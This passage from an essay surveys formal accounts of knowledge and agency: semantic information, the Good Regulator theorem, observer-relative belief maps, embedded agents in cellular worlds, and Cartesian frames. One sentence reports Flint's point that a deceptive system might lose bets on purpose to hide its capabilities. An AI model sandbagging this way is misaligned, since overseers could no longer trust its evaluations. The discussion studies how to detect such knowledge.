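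The economic model that johnswentworth described in the same comments may offer a better solution. A medieval smith wants to treat iron differently depending on its composition. If he can't tell two kinds apart, he has to treat them the same way, so his ignorance constrains what he can do, like a limited budget. A piece of paper with different symbols for different kinds of iron loosens the constraint. A map would do the same for a ship's navigator, who could use it to steer differently along different coasts, and it would loosen the constraint even if the ship sank before he used it. But the model requires us to decide who could use the map and what actions they could take, which Flint had hoped to avoid.

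### Information a system needs to survive

Most of these definitions lack a goal. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, use continued existence as the goal. They define semantic information as the part of a system's information about its environment that causally affects whether the system persists.

To apply the definition, you choose a system, an environment, a period of time and the probabilities of different starting conditions. You also choose a viability function, which scores how well the system has maintained itself by the end of the period. You then scramble some of the initial correlations between the system and the environment, keep the laws that govern both unchanged, and see whether the score changes. The semantic information is the smallest amount of mutual information you can leave in place without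 changing the score.

For example, light leaves marks on the rocks in a field, but swapping rocks between fields won't make them more likely to crumble within a year, so the marks are not semantic information. If you move birds that have hidden food for the winter into random forests, they won't be able to find the food, and more of them will die. Their memories of the hiding places are therefore semantic information.

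Kolchinsky and Wolpert also model an agent looking for food, which is equally likely to be in any of five places in a row, numbered 1 to 5. The agent starts at 3, knows where the food is and moves towards it. It eats as soon as it is within one place of the food, and dies if it goes without food for too long.

The agent starts with log₂ 5, or about 2.32 bits, of information about the food's location. But if the food is at 2, 3 or 4, the agent can eat without moving. It doesn't need to tell those three places apart, only to know whether the food is at 1, at 5 or somewhere in the middle. These possibilities have probabilities of 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5, so the semantic information is

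2 × (1/5) × log₂ 5 + (3/5) × log₂(5/3) ≈ 1.37 bits.

The other 0.95 bits make no difference to the agent's survival. If you scramble everything, so that the agent heads for a place picked at random, it misses the food in 6 of the 25 combinations of food and target. With the food at 1, for instance, it starves if its target is 3, 4 or 5.

The definition counts information that affects survival, whether it helps or harms. A bacterium that senses food and swims away from it has semantic information too. Kolchinsky and Wolpert distinguish help from harm with a separate quantity, the value of the information, which is negative for this bacterium.

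The definition handles most of Flint's counterexamples. A map stored as zeros and ones counts if the system needs it, because the encoding makes no difference to mutual information. The rock and a camera that never uses its recordings both have almost no semantic information. The definition is worse at distinguishing recordings from models. An animal with a raw recording of where food is will survive as reliably as one with a finished map if it has time to work through the recording, so the definition separates the two only over shorter periods.

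Whether the sinking ship has semantic information depends on which ships you include in the range of starting conditions. If every ship is heading for a fatal storm, scrambling their maps doesn't affect their survival, so the maps contain no semantic information. If most of the ships will survive the voyage and later need their maps to avoid rocks, scrambling the maps lowers the average chance of survival, so even a doomed ship's map contains semantic information. The vacuum cleaner is a harder case, because if its model of human psychology has no effect on whether it keeps running, the model contains no semantic information, even though it is exactly what Flint wants to detect.

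Kolchinsky and Wolpert object to theories in which a scientist assigns a goal to the system from outside, but they admit that a scientist has to choose the viability function too. They reply that the viability function applies to any physical system, and that almost any goal requires a system to go on existing. They choose the negative of the uncertainty about the system's final state. A living cell can have its atoms in only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements, so if its state is very uncertain, it is probably dead. But low uncertainty doesn't guarantee that the system is still the same kind of thing, since humans and rhinoceroses, for example, both have low uncertainty.

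*Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to a simulated forager, using its expected lifetime as the viability function. The forager burns fuel as it crosses a square at constant speed. When it senses food within a certain distance, it turns towards the food and refuels if it gets close enough. The researchers scramble the forager's information by adding noise to its sensor, so that its new heading can fall anywhere within a fraction η of the full circle, centred on the right direction. Each sighting then gives the forager log₂(1/η) bits. The researchers simulated 10,000 lives at each of 200 noise levels.

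A little noise had almost no effect on the forager's lifetime, but past a critical level, called the semantic threshold, its lifetime fell steeply. This is because the forager only has to get close enough to food to collect it. If it can sense food ten times as far away as it can collect it, a heading that is wrong by up to about 5.7 degrees will still bring it close enough. It therefore needs about 5 bits per sighting. A perfect sensor would give it infinitely many, because specifying an exact direction takes unlimited precision.

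### Learning to be an agent

The food-seeking agent and the forager both respond to food in a fixed way that their designers chose. Räz (2016), in *The Necessity of Learning for Agency*, argues that such a system isn't an agent. His thesis, "No Agency Without Learning", is that agency requires control over one's actions, and that this control has to come from a learning process. People, he says, aren't born able to act, but learn to by affecting the world and noticing how it responds. Agency in this sense requires more than states, inputs and actions, which even a thermostat has.

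Räz illustrates the thesis with a simple learning program that plays a defender in a game. An attacker shows an arrow pointing left or right, then moves one step, and the defender must move the same way to block it. At first the defender doesn't know what the arrows mean. For each arrow, both responses start with a weight of 1, and the defender chooses between them at random in proportion to their weights. In the simplest version, each successful block adds 1 to the weight of the response that produced it. After eight successful blocks against a right arrow, the weights for that arrow are 9 and 1, so the defender responds to it correctly 90% of the time.

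Räz compares this program with two others. The designers wired the correct responses into one, so it blocks every attack from the first round. The other always moves at random. He denies that either is even a candidate for agency, because the designers settled everything about its behaviour apart from the random choices. The same is true of the learning program in the first round. Later, its weights reflect its history of successes, which its designers did not choose, so he thinks we can call its moves actions in a very rudimentary sense. He admits that the designers still chose the learning rule and the possible connections between arrows and moves.

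The environment can also change. Suppose that after 250 rounds the attacker starts pointing the wrong way. The hard-wired defender will be wrong every time, while the learning program can recover. It recovers faster if its weights fade back towards their starting values, but the fading also lowers the success rate it can reach while the arrows keep the same meaning.

Räz's thesis is about agency rather than knowledge, but it has a consequence for explanations of knowledge based on an agent's relation to its environment. Suppose an engineer copies a trained defender's weights into a new machine. Both machines will respond to arrows in the same way, but only the original learned to do so. By Räz's standard, the copy does not own its responses until it has done some learning itself.

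Kolchinsky and Wolpert leave history out of their definition of semantic information so that it also covers newly built systems. They therefore reject the theory that a black spot in a frog's visual field means "fly" because snapping at such spots helped the frog's ancestors to eat. On their definition, if the copied machine's survival depended on blocking attacks, its weights would carry as much semantic information as the original's. This seems the better answer for knowledge, whatever we think about agency, because a copied map is as useful as the original, and a navigator who inherits one knows where the rocks are.

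### What is multiplication about?

Mathematics is the hardest case for this view. In the comments on Flint's opening essay, duck_master described waking up not knowing what 384,384 × 20,201 was, then using a calculator to learn that it is 7,764,941,184. That looks like a gain in knowledge, but the answer could not have been different, so nothing can have mutual information with it, as with the bit that is always 0. You also can't rerun the shipping container example with a different product, or move duck_master to a world where the multiplication has a different answer.

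Someone who holds this view could reply that arithmetic is about things like crates and bolts. A merchant with 20,201 crates of 384,384 bolts each needs to know the total number of bolts. To test for this knowledge, we could pick the two numbers at random and check whether the merchant's state varies with the total. The state of a merchant who has multiplied the numbers does, but the state of one who has only written them down varies with the total just as reliably, because the two numbers determine it. The measure therefore does not distinguish between them. Whether computation can add knowledge at all is a separate dispute.

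For abstract facts, duck_master suggested instead that an agent knows a fact if it would state it when asked a suitable question, or bet heavily on it. Flint accepted this standard for agents we can trust, but noted that a deceptive system might lose bets on purpose to seem less capable than it is. The standard also doesn't identify what in the environment the fact is about.

duck_master guessed that to know whether the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, is true, a rock would need a proof inscribed on it. But then a mathematician could check the proof by examining only the rock, which should be impossible if knowledge needs an environment to be about. The best reply is probably that the marks are a proof only to someone who can read the notation, so the rock's knowledge still depends on something outside it. But that makes the knowledge depend on a reader, who is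 not what the proof is about.

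## The view that a model is an observer's reading of the agent

If a proof carved on a rock means something only to a reader, perhaps an agent's internal states are beliefs only under an observer's interpretation. The agent's learning rule would allow that interpretation, but it would also allow others.

This view developed from a claim in cybernetics that appears to give observers no role. Conant and Ashby (1970) argued in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* that anything that regulates a system successfully, as a thermostat regulates a room, has to be a model of that system. If so, engineers would not be wasting their time by building models, and a brain that keeps its owner alive would have to learn by modeling its environment.

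### What Conant and Ashby proved

In their setup, a system is in state s with a fixed probability for each state. The regulator responds with an action r, and s and r determine an outcome z. The regulator is optimal if it minimizes the uncertainty about the outcome, H(Z). It counts as a model of the system if its action is a function of the system's state, r = h(s).

Suppose a room is cold on half of all days and hot on the rest. The regulator can turn on a gas heater, an electric heater or a cooler. Either heater makes a cold room comfortable and the cooler makes a hot room comfortable, while any other choice leaves the room uncomfortable. A regulator that makes the room comfortable every day is optimal, because the outcome is certain.

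The proof has two steps. First, everything an optimal regulator does in a given state must lead to the same outcome. If it sometimes used a heater on cold days and sometimes a cooler, the room would sometimes be comfortable and sometimes not. Shifting a little probability towards the more common outcome would reduce the uncertainty, so the regulator would not be optimal. Second, if all its actions in a given state have the same outcome, it can settle on one of them and lose nothing. A regulator that tosses a coin on cold days to choose between two heaters could always use the same one instead. Its action would then be a function of the state of the room.

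But the coin-tossing regulator was already optimal, and it isn't a model. Conant and Ashby admitted such regulators could exist but dismissed them as "unnecessarily complex", so their theorem covers only the simplest optimal regulators, despite the word "every" in the title. The mathematician John Baez drew attention to the problem in a 2016 blog post, though he found the paper so hard to follow that he had to guess at the theorem. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, adds that a regulator without randomness isn't always the simplest to build, since removing noise from a design can take extra work.

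The words "optimal" and "model" also have weaker meanings here than they usually do. A regulator that cools the room on cold days and heats it on hot ones counts as optimal, because the room is always uncomfortable, which leaves no uncertainty about the outcome. To show how little "model" requires, Thobani imagines a golf course where the ground slopes so that the ball rolls into the hole whatever the angle of the putter. The simplest regulator holds the putter at one angle, say 63 degrees. A constant angle is still a function of the hole's position, so the putter counts as a model of the hole.

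### When a regulator has to store a model

In *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), John Wentworth, who described the medieval smith under the name johnswentworth, points out another problem with the proof. It lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a regulator that simply copies the state to its output counts as a model. The proof still works if the regulator has only indirect evidence, as long as the evidence is enough to work out the state. But it then shows only that the simplest optimal regulator behaves as if it first worked out the state and then acted on it. A table that listed an action for each piece of evidence would behave the same way.

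Wentworth then gives conditions under which a regulator must store a model. The regulator receives information in two batches. It stores a summary of the first, then receives the second, which determines its task. It has to act as well as possible while storing as little as possible. The tasks must also be varied enough that whenever two versions of the first batch justify different probabilities for the system's state, at least one task has a different best action for each. Under these conditions, the stored summary must correspond exactly to the Bayesian probabilities for the system's state given the first batch.

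Suppose the counting agent sees ten tosses, stores a summary and then has to accept or refuse a bet on the eleventh. If the bet is always at even odds, the agent only needs to remember which side came up more often. If the price can be anything, it has to store the number of heads. After seven heads, it estimates the chance of another at 0.667, so it should refuse to pay 70 cents for a bet that pays $1 on heads. After eight, its estimate is 0.75, so it should accept. For any two of the eleven possible totals, there is a price at which the agent should accept the bet after one and refuse it after the other. It can forget the order of the tosses, which makes no difference to any bet. The smallest adequate summary therefore reduces the 1,024 possible sequences to 11 cases, one for each probability distribution the agent could have reached by Bayes' rule.

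*A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* proves a version of the original result, about minimizing uncertainty, for regulators with imperfect knowledge of their environment. Wentworth's theorem comes closer to the ordinary meaning of "model", but it doesn't apply to a regulator that has more memory than it needs or only one task. In 2025, Virgo and colleagues instead kept the claim about every good regulator and changed what counts as a model.

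### Reading beliefs into states

Their approach builds on an idea from 2021, when Virgo and colleagues defined an interpretation map, which assigns a belief to each internal state of a machine. It comes with a model of how some hidden fact produces the machine's inputs, and the two have to be consistent with the machine's update rule. When an input s moves the machine from state x to state x′, the belief at x′ must be the one that Bayes' rule gives when applied to the belief at x. If the hidden fact doesn't change over time, this means that for every hypothesis h about it,

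ψ(h | x) × p(s | h) = p(s | x) × ψ(h | x′),

where ψ is the belief, p(s | h) comes from the model, and p(s | x) is the probability of the input given both.

The counting agent has at least two consistent interpretations. Under the first, it is estimating a bias that could be anything from 0 to 1. Under the second, it assumes that the bias is either 0.75 or 0.25 and is working out which. Only the difference between the two counts then matters, because each head multiplies the odds in favour of the 0.75 coin by 3 and each tail divides them by 3. At (8, 4) the odds are 3⁴ to 1, or 81 to 1, so the agent is about 98.8% sure that it has the 0.75 coin. It gives heads on the next toss a probability of 0.744, compared with 0.667 under the first interpretation.

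The agent's readout is 0.667, which gives an observer a reason to prefer the first interpretation. But the 2021 definition does not use readouts, and someone would still have to decide that this number is the agent's estimate of the chance of heads.

The update rule excludes some interpretations. Virgo and colleagues show that if a machine with finitely many states can move at random from any state to any other on any input, its beliefs must be the same in every state. Bayes' rule gives one new belief for each input the machine considers possible, and since that input could lead to any state, every state must have that belief. An experimenter could therefore check whether a machine allows a particular interpretation by finding out which transitions are possible. The experimenter could not use the transitions to determine which of the allowed interpretations is correct, although the designer's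 intentions or the machine's evolutionary history might favour one.

### The 2025 theorem

Virgo and colleagues use a simpler kind of belief for their theorem, a set of possible environment states with no probabilities. The agent is certain if the set contains only one state, and knows nothing about which state is real if the set contains all of them.

The theorem is about the coupled system described at the start, in which the agent's state x and the environment's state y move together to h(x, y). It uses three definitions:

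- The good set G contains the pairs (x, y) that an observer counts as success. For a thermostat, these might be all the pairs in which the room is between 19 °C and 25 °C. For an animal, they might be all the pairs in which its own body temperature is healthy.
- A regulating set K is a non-empty part of G that the system never leaves, so if (x, y) is in K, then h(x, y) is too. The agent is a good regulator if such a set exists, which means that it has to succeed from some starting points but not from all of them.
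- A consistent belief map ψ assigns a set of environment states, ψ(x), to each agent state x. Suppose the environment is in one of the states in ψ(x), the agent takes the action r(x), and the input is s. Some new environment states are compatible with all this and others are not. Every compatible one must belong to ψ(u(x, s)), the belief assigned to the agent's next state.

The new belief may include extra possibilities as well, which amounts to forgetting something.

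Let K be any set of pairs (x, y), and let ψ(x) be the set of all y for which (x, y) is in K. The agent's goal is met at (x, y) if that pair is in G. By Theorem 3.4, K is a regulating set if and only if ψ is a consistent belief map, at least one agent state has a non-empty belief, and in every state the agent believes that its goal is met.

The main step in the proof is to show that the system never leaves K if and only if ψ is consistent. If a pair (x, y) is in K, then y is one of the possibilities in ψ(x). The environment moves to y′ and emits s, and the agent moves to u(x, s). If the system can't leave K, the pair (u(x, s), y′) is also in K, so y′ is one of the possibilities in the agent's next belief. Consistency requires this because the old belief and the new input leave y′ open. The same steps in reverse prove the converse.

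The other two conditions follow from the definitions. K is non-empty exactly when some agent state has a non-empty belief. K lies inside G exactly when the agent's goal is met in every possibility its beliefs allow.

An observer can therefore always interpret a good regulator as having a correct model of its environment and believing that it is succeeding. This is true even of an agent that regulates only itself. In one of Conant and Ashby's examples, a cow in a stream of icy air generates extra heat before its blood cools. Although the goal concerns only the cow's body, the belief map is about the cow's surroundings, including the air.

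### One rule, two beliefs

A small example shows how much depends on the environment and the goal. A hidden bit y is either L or R and never changes. At each step a sensor shows y, and the agent copies it into its own state. The observer's goal is for the agent's state to equal y, so G contains (L, L) and (R, R). At (L, L), the sensor shows L, so the system stays there. The same is true at (R, R), so G is itself a regulating set. In G, the agent's state L is paired only with y = L, so the observer reads that state as the belief "y is L".

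Inverting the sensor makes it show R when y is L and L when y is R. The agent still copies what it sees, so the system moves from (L, L) to (R, L) and from (R, R) to (L, R). Both moves take the system out of G, so no regulating set exists and the agent fails at its old task.

But suppose the goal is for the agent's state to be the opposite of y. At (L, R) the inverted sensor shows L, so the system stays there, as it does at (R, L). These two pairs form a regulating set for the new goal. The only value of y paired with state L is now R, so the observer reads the same state as "y is R".

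The agent's rule is "copy the sensor" in both cases. An engineer who took the agent apart would find nothing to show which belief the state L stands for. Even with the sensor unchanged, an observer could read L as "y is R" by supposing that the agent wrongly believes its sensor is inverted.

Two observers can also agree about the goal and the environment but disagree about the agent's beliefs. Suppose the sensor works normally and every combination of state and bit counts as success. The set of all four pairs is a regulating set, and it gives an agent that never knows what y is. But (L, L) and (R, R) alone also form a regulating set for this goal, and they give an agent that is certain of y.

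This becomes an example of learning if the agent starts in a blank state and its state must match y from the first step onwards. The environment's state then has to record whether the first step has happened. The blank state is paired with both values of y and the next state with only one, so the agent's belief narrows from two possibilities to one. If you invert both the sensor and the goal, the belief narrows by just as much, but state L has the opposite meaning.

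### Doorstops, detectives and a rock

Researchers in artificial life have built many agents that perform their tasks with no apparent model. A doorstop is an extreme case. It has one state, no sensor and no choice of action, but it holds the door open, so the theorem applies to it. Its one state is paired with every environment state in the regulating set. An observer can therefore interpret the doorstop as believing that the world is in one of the states from which the door will stay open. This belief never changes, though it may cover a complicated range of winds, hinges and passers-by.

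Virgo and colleagues call this a trivial interpretation and doubt that it should be taken seriously. They contrast the doorstop with a detective who looks for clues and speaks to witnesses until only one suspect remains. If there are eight suspects and each of three clues rules out half of those left, the detective's belief shrinks from eight possibilities to four, then two, then one. The detective solves the case through complex feedback between their own state and the environment's, and Virgo and colleagues describe the two states as highly "intertwined".

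A theorem about every good regulator has to allow trivial models, because a doorstop is a good regulator. If the definition of a model excluded the unchanging belief that an observer attributes to the doorstop, the theorem would be false. The theorem therefore doesn't support Conant and Ashby's advice that designers should start by building a model, since a designer can keep a door open with a doorstop without first building a model.

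It is hard to say which models are trivial in cases between the doorstop and the detective. Suppose we replace the agent that copies its sensor with one that ignores its sensor and never changes state. The hidden bit never changes either, so if this agent starts in state L and y is L, the two will match forever. The pairs (L, L) and (R, R) again form a regulating set, and we can again interpret state L as the belief "y is L". The stuck agent's belief depends on its state, just as the copying agent's does, although it has never used its sensor. The difference shows up only if both agents have to start in the blank state, because the stuck agent will stay blank and fail.

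Thobani uses a stranger example against the internal model principle, a family of stricter theorems that control theorists have developed since the 1970s. Waves hitting a beach alternate between high and low. If the first wave is high, it throws a rock far up the beach, and if it is low, it drags the rock down to the seabed. Later waves never move the rock. The rock also contains a kind of clock, perhaps a reliable pattern of radiation. You could work out the height of every later wave from the rock's position and the reading on its clock. Thobani shows that the rock meets the principle's criteria for having an internal model of the waves, though it obviously doesn't use that model for anything.

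The rock has a consistent belief map too. If it is on the beach, an observer can read it as believing, on even ticks of its clock, that the wave is high and, on odd ticks, that the wave is low. These beliefs change exactly as the waves do.

Thobani concludes that a real model has to make predictions that an agent can use to guide its behaviour. The spring in a bicycle's suspension fails this test. Its length depends on the height of the ground under the wheel, but you couldn't take the bicycle off the road and use the spring to simulate the bumps ahead. The doorstop and the rock presumably fail too. This test seems closer to what most people mean by a model. But Thobani accepts that whether something is a model then depends partly on who or what is using it, so knowledge still depends on something besides the machine's states and its rule.

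### Is the belief a fact about the agent?

Virgo and colleagues accept that the observer has to choose which part of the world to treat as the agent, what the agent is trying to do, and how it does it. The agent's beliefs may therefore seem to be facts about the observer rather than the agent. Virgo and colleagues follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who said that people take a stance towards something when they treat it as having beliefs and goals. The stance is optional, but it works only if the thing's behaviour contains real patterns.

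The real pattern in the copying agent is that if its state matches y at the start, it will keep matching y with the ordinary sensor. An observer who expected the same with the inverted sensor would be wrong, and one more step would show the error.

This answers the objection that an observer can read anything into anything. It doesn't give Flint the test he wanted for the robot vacuum cleaner, because whether the machine is dangerous doesn't depend on how anyone interprets it. An investigator could instead ask the factual question of whether the machine's rule allows an observer to read a model of human psychology into it. But the example of the rock suggests that far too many machines would pass that test.

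Virgo and colleagues suggest several ways to remove the observer. One is to study every possible agent, every possible goal and every way of achieving it, perhaps with category theory, the mathematics of how structures relate to one another. Nobody would then have to choose among these, but state L would still mean "y is L" under some interpretations and "y is R" under others.

Another option is to score the interpretations and prefer the best. In 2021, Virgo and colleagues mentioned one possible standard, by which the best model is the one that most closely matches the true environment. They thought this standard might lie behind the free energy principle, an influential theory of how living things infer and act. State L would then mean "y is L" with the ordinary sensor and "y is R" with the inverted one, which is surely what most people would say. But the environment would then determine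 what the agent's states are about, so this comes close to the view that knowledge needs an environment.

The last suggestion comes from biology, where some theorists treat self-maintenance as more fundamental than any other goal we might attribute to an organism. The good set would then contain all the pairs in which the system still exists, much as Kolchinsky and Wolpert define semantic information in terms of survival. An organism would have a goal that no observer had picked, although more than one regulating set might still fit that goal. The proposal helps less with machines, because a counting agent that is completely wrong about its coin survives as well as one that is right, so we can't use its survival to determine what its counts are about.

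## The view that one set of rules yields both agent and environment

The views described so far start with an agent and an environment separated by an interface. One can also start with the whole world, which runs on a single set of rules, and look for the agent inside it. This means starting with the function h, which updates the agent's state and the environment's state together, and splitting the world into two machines afterwards.

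On this view, both answers about where knowledge comes from are right, but at different levels. The world's rules and starting state determine everything that follows, including everything an agent learns. But an agent is a part of the world that we pick out, and the rest of the world affects it, so what it learns depends on its surroundings.

### A world made of cells

Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. A live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. All other cells are dead at the next step. A table with 512 entries, one for each pattern of a cell and its neighbours, would describe everything that can happen.

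If the only live cells on the grid form a 2 by 2 block, the block never changes, because each cell has three live neighbours. If you add one more live cell beside it, two of the block's cells have four live neighbours and die at the next step. The rule is the same in both cases, but you can't predict what the block will do without knowing the 12 cells around it. To predict the whole grid, you need only the rule and the grid's current state. The rule alone isn't enough, because nothing ever happens on an empty grid.

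In *The World Is Bigger!*, Alex Lewandowski and colleagues define a general class of such worlds, which they call universal-local environments. Each state of the world puts a symbol in every cell, with all but finitely many cells blank, and a fixed rule turns one state into the next. The rule has to meet two conditions:

- It is universal, meaning that from a suitable starting state it can carry out any computation. Some patterns in the Game of Life work as a universal computer.
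- It is local, meaning that each cell's next state depends only on itself and a finite set of other cells, in the same way everywhere.

The boundary of a region is the outside cells that, together with the region, determine the region's next state. For one cell in the Game of Life, these are its eight neighbours, so its next state depends on a 3 by 3 block. Each neighbour has neighbours of its own, so the cell's state two steps ahead depends on a 5 by 5 block. Its state k steps ahead depends on a square block with sides of 2k + 1 cells, which for ten steps contains 441 cells.

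An embedded automaton is an agent made of such cells. Some hold its internal state, some its inputs and some its outputs. Its update rule is what the world's rule does to its internal cells over k steps, where k is the number of steps, possibly large, that the world needs to run one step of the agent.

If the agent's input cells are exactly the k-step boundary of its internal cells, then by Proposition 2 the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model in reinforcement learning, and acts in it like any other agent with a memory. The internal cells and their boundary determine the internal cells k steps later, so the agent's next state depends only on its current state and its input, as an update function requires. The process is partially observable because the agent sees only its input cells.

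A decision process also has to specify what would happen if the agent acted differently. But in the proof, the hidden state is the state of the whole world, including the agent's own cells, so it already determines what the agent will do. To consider a different action, one has to imagine overwriting the output cells, which the world's rule would not do from that state.

### The big world hypothesis

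By Proposition 3, an embedded agent's size limits what it can do. With 100 internal cells that are each live or dead, it has at most 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If its input never changes, it must eventually repeat itself, and some patterns of behaviour are impossible for it. The counting agent would hit this limit too. Even if it could store each count as a binary number in 50 cells, it would run out of room after about 1.1 quadrillion heads.

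Lewandowski and colleagues add two more limits. An agent needs enough cells to hold its working parts, so it can't read or change arbitrarily small details of the world. The world may also need several steps to carry out one step of the agent, so some events will be over before the agent can respond.

They connect these limits to the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is bigger than the agent, so the agent may do better to keep adapting than to look for one final solution. For example, suppose a coin switches between a 90% and a 10% chance of heads every 1,000 tosses. An agent that can store only one fixed estimate can predict no more than 50% of the tosses correctly. If it follows the most recent tosses instead, it will predict about 90% correctly, except just after each switch. An agent with enough memory to store the schedule of switches could learn it once and then stop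 learning.

Other researchers have built the hypothesis into their experiments by capping an agent's memory, computing power or energy use. In a universal-local environment, researchers don't need to impose a cap, and even a bigger agent is smaller than its world. AIXI, an uncomputable ideal agent devised by Marcus Hutter, has no such limit only because it is not part of the world it plans for.

### Interactivity

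Lewandowski and colleagues also propose a measure of how well an embedded agent can keep adapting, which they call interactivity. It uses algorithmic complexity, K, the length of the shortest program that produces a given sequence. An agent's behaviour is the sequence of its inputs and outputs, and its interactivity over the next T steps is

K(next T steps) − K(next T steps, given the past).

Suppose the next stretch of behaviour is 1,000 bits long. If every bit is 0, a very short program can produce it, so the interactivity is close to zero. If the bits are fair coin tosses, the shortest program is almost certainly about 1,000 bits long, but knowing the past doesn't make it any shorter, so the interactivity is again close to zero. Interactivity is high only when behaviour is complex in itself but predictable from what came before.

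They call the link between this measure and adaptive behaviour a thesis because they regard it as speculative and philosophical. There is reason to doubt it. A machine that keeps repeating the same 1,000 random bits has an interactivity of about 1,000 bits, since the sequence is complex and the past contains all of it, but few people would call the machine adaptive.

According to their Theorem 1, an agent's capacity limits its interactivity, and a larger agent can achieve a higher level. The proof of this limit treats the agent as the source of all its behaviour, although that behaviour includes its inputs. If the environment repeatedly fed a tiny agent the same 1,000 random bits, those inputs alone would seem to give it an interactivity of about 1,000 bits. The limit seems more likely to hold for an agent that produces all its own inputs, which is the kind they tested.

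### An agent that sees only its own actions

No program can calculate algorithmic complexity in general, so the experiments use prediction error instead. The agent consists of a policy and a predictor. The policy is a neural network that takes the agent's last action and produces the next one. Each action is a list of 1,000 numbers. The predictor takes an action and estimates the actions that will follow, giving more weight to the nearer ones. The agent receives no input other than its own actions.

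Each step of the experiment works like this:

1. The policy plans ten actions ahead.
2. A frozen copy of the predictor predicts them, and the program adds up its squared errors.
3. Another copy predicts the same actions but learns from each error as it goes, and the program adds up its squared errors too.
4. The program adjusts the policy's weights slightly to widen the gap between the two totals.
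5. The policy produces one real action, and the real predictor learns from it.

The gap is a proxy for interactivity. It is large when the policy produces actions that the predictor can't yet predict but can quickly learn to.

Lewandowski and colleagues compared policies built from deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix, with policies built from nonlinear networks, which also replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU). The nonlinear policy's score collapsed, and its actions had no predictable structure. The linear policy maintained its score by producing waves that kept changing. A linear predictor could follow these waves over short stretches but had to keep learning to follow them for longer. The linear network's score rose slightly with width and a lot with depth, although it also fluctuated more in deeper networks.

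Lewandowski and colleagues attribute the benefit of depth to its effect on how fast a linear network can change. Extra layers don't let the network represent anything new, because multiplying by several matrices in a row is the same as multiplying by a single matrix.

The networks had at most four layers, but each adjustment to the policy must account for ten planned actions, so the calculation is equivalent to training a network 40 layers deep. Lewandowski and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of training can be unstable, and that this may partly explain why the nonlinear networks failed. The results are therefore weak evidence that nonlinear learners in general can't keep adapting.

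These results are better evidence that a learner can keep producing new things for itself to learn. Starting from random weights with no outside data, the linear agent kept producing actions that it still had to learn to predict. But it learned only about its own behaviour. The score also rewards learning by definition, because if the predictor stops learning, the two copies make the same errors and the gap is zero.

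The agent could keep surprising itself because its predictor had access to the actions but not to the policy's weights, which kept changing. If we call only the predictor the learner, the policy is its environment. So whether this agent had an environment to learn about depends on which part of it we call the learner.

### Does the world mark out its agents?

Every finite set of cells in a universal-local environment has a boundary. A square that contains a computer, a square of empty space and 100 cells scattered across the grid all have internal states that change according to their boundaries and a fixed rule. The definitions therefore do little to separate agents from other regions.

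They also tie an agent to particular cells. A glider in the Game of Life is a pattern of five live cells that reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. After 40 steps it has moved ten cells across and ten up or down, so a small region around its starting point is empty. If an agent can move like this, we need a way to follow it.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) had earlier gone further in removing the line between agent and environment. It first puts the agent's code and memory inside the environment, which can rewrite both, while an ideal computer outside the world still runs the code. In this setup, no agent can do as well as every other agent in every environment, because some environment always gives it a reward of 0 and all other agents a reward of 1. The paper then removes the outside computer, so that the environment itself runs the agent.

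Let πₜ be the contents of the agent's memory at time t, including its code. The value of a history is then

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) × [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

where the sum is over all possible next contents πₜ. The function ρ gives the probability of each, u scores the history so far, and γₜ sets how much the score at time t counts. Ordinary formulas of this kind have one term for the agent's choice of action and another for the environment's response. This one has only ρ. The best agent is the starting program π₁, up to some maximum length, that has the highest value.

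In Orseau and Ring's Game of Life example, the designer fills a square of cells with any starting pattern, part of which is the agent's "heart". Gliders from outside the square can destroy the heart. The score is 1 while the heart survives and 0 afterwards, so the best starting pattern is the one whose heart survives longest on average.

On this view, the boundary between this agent and its environment may blur or disappear as soon as the two interact. The heart may move away from its original cells, and πₜ is then just a window onto whichever part of the world the score depends on. Only the programmers who write π₁ make a real choice, and they are also part of the environment.

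Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, agree that this model seems to capture all the problems of being part of the world, but they doubt that it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. The heart example supports their doubt. Orseau and Ring suggest that the agent may need to learn about its surroundings to survive, but a row of eaters could protect the heart instead. Eaters are Game of Life patterns that can absorb a glider and return to their original shape. If all the gliders arrive along a few known paths, a heart behind these eaters could survive indefinitely without learning anything, and the formula would rank it as highly as the cleverest learner.

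Orseau and Ring admit that we know very little about ρ, which in our case is the universe. They also accept that their framework may be a step backward for narrow AI, because it hides the loop of actions and observations. Anyone who wants to say what an agent has learned has to restore that loop, and so has to decide where the agent ends and its environment begins.

### Cartesian frames

Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames are a way to compare different divisions of the world into agent and environment. In *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he defines a frame over a set W of possible worlds as a set A of options for the agent, a set E of options for the environment, and a function that takes one option from each set and gives a world in W. You can write a frame as a table with a row for each of the agent's options and a column for each of the environment's. Garrabrant treats a frame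 as a way of dividing the world rather than a basic feature of it, so one set of worlds can have many frames.

In his main example there are four possible worlds, depending on whether it rains and whether someone carries an umbrella. An agent controls a fact if it has one option that guarantees the fact and another that rules it out. It observes a fact if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches one of them when the fact is true and the other when it is false. Four frames over these worlds give very different results:

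| Agent | Agent's options | Environment's options | What it controls | What it observes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person who can't see the weather | 2 | 2 | The umbrella | Nothing |
| A person who can see the weather | 4 | 2 | The umbrella, and whether it matches the weather | The rain |
| A powerless bystander | 1 | 4 | Nothing | Everything |
| The person and the weather together | 4 | 1 | Everything | Nothing |

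The person who can see the weather has four options: always carry the umbrella, never carry it, carry it only if it rains, or carry it only if it's sunny. The bystander observes everything in a trivial sense. It has only one option, so "this" and "that" are the same in any policy such as "do this if it rains and that if it doesn't", and the bystander carries out every such policy by taking that option.

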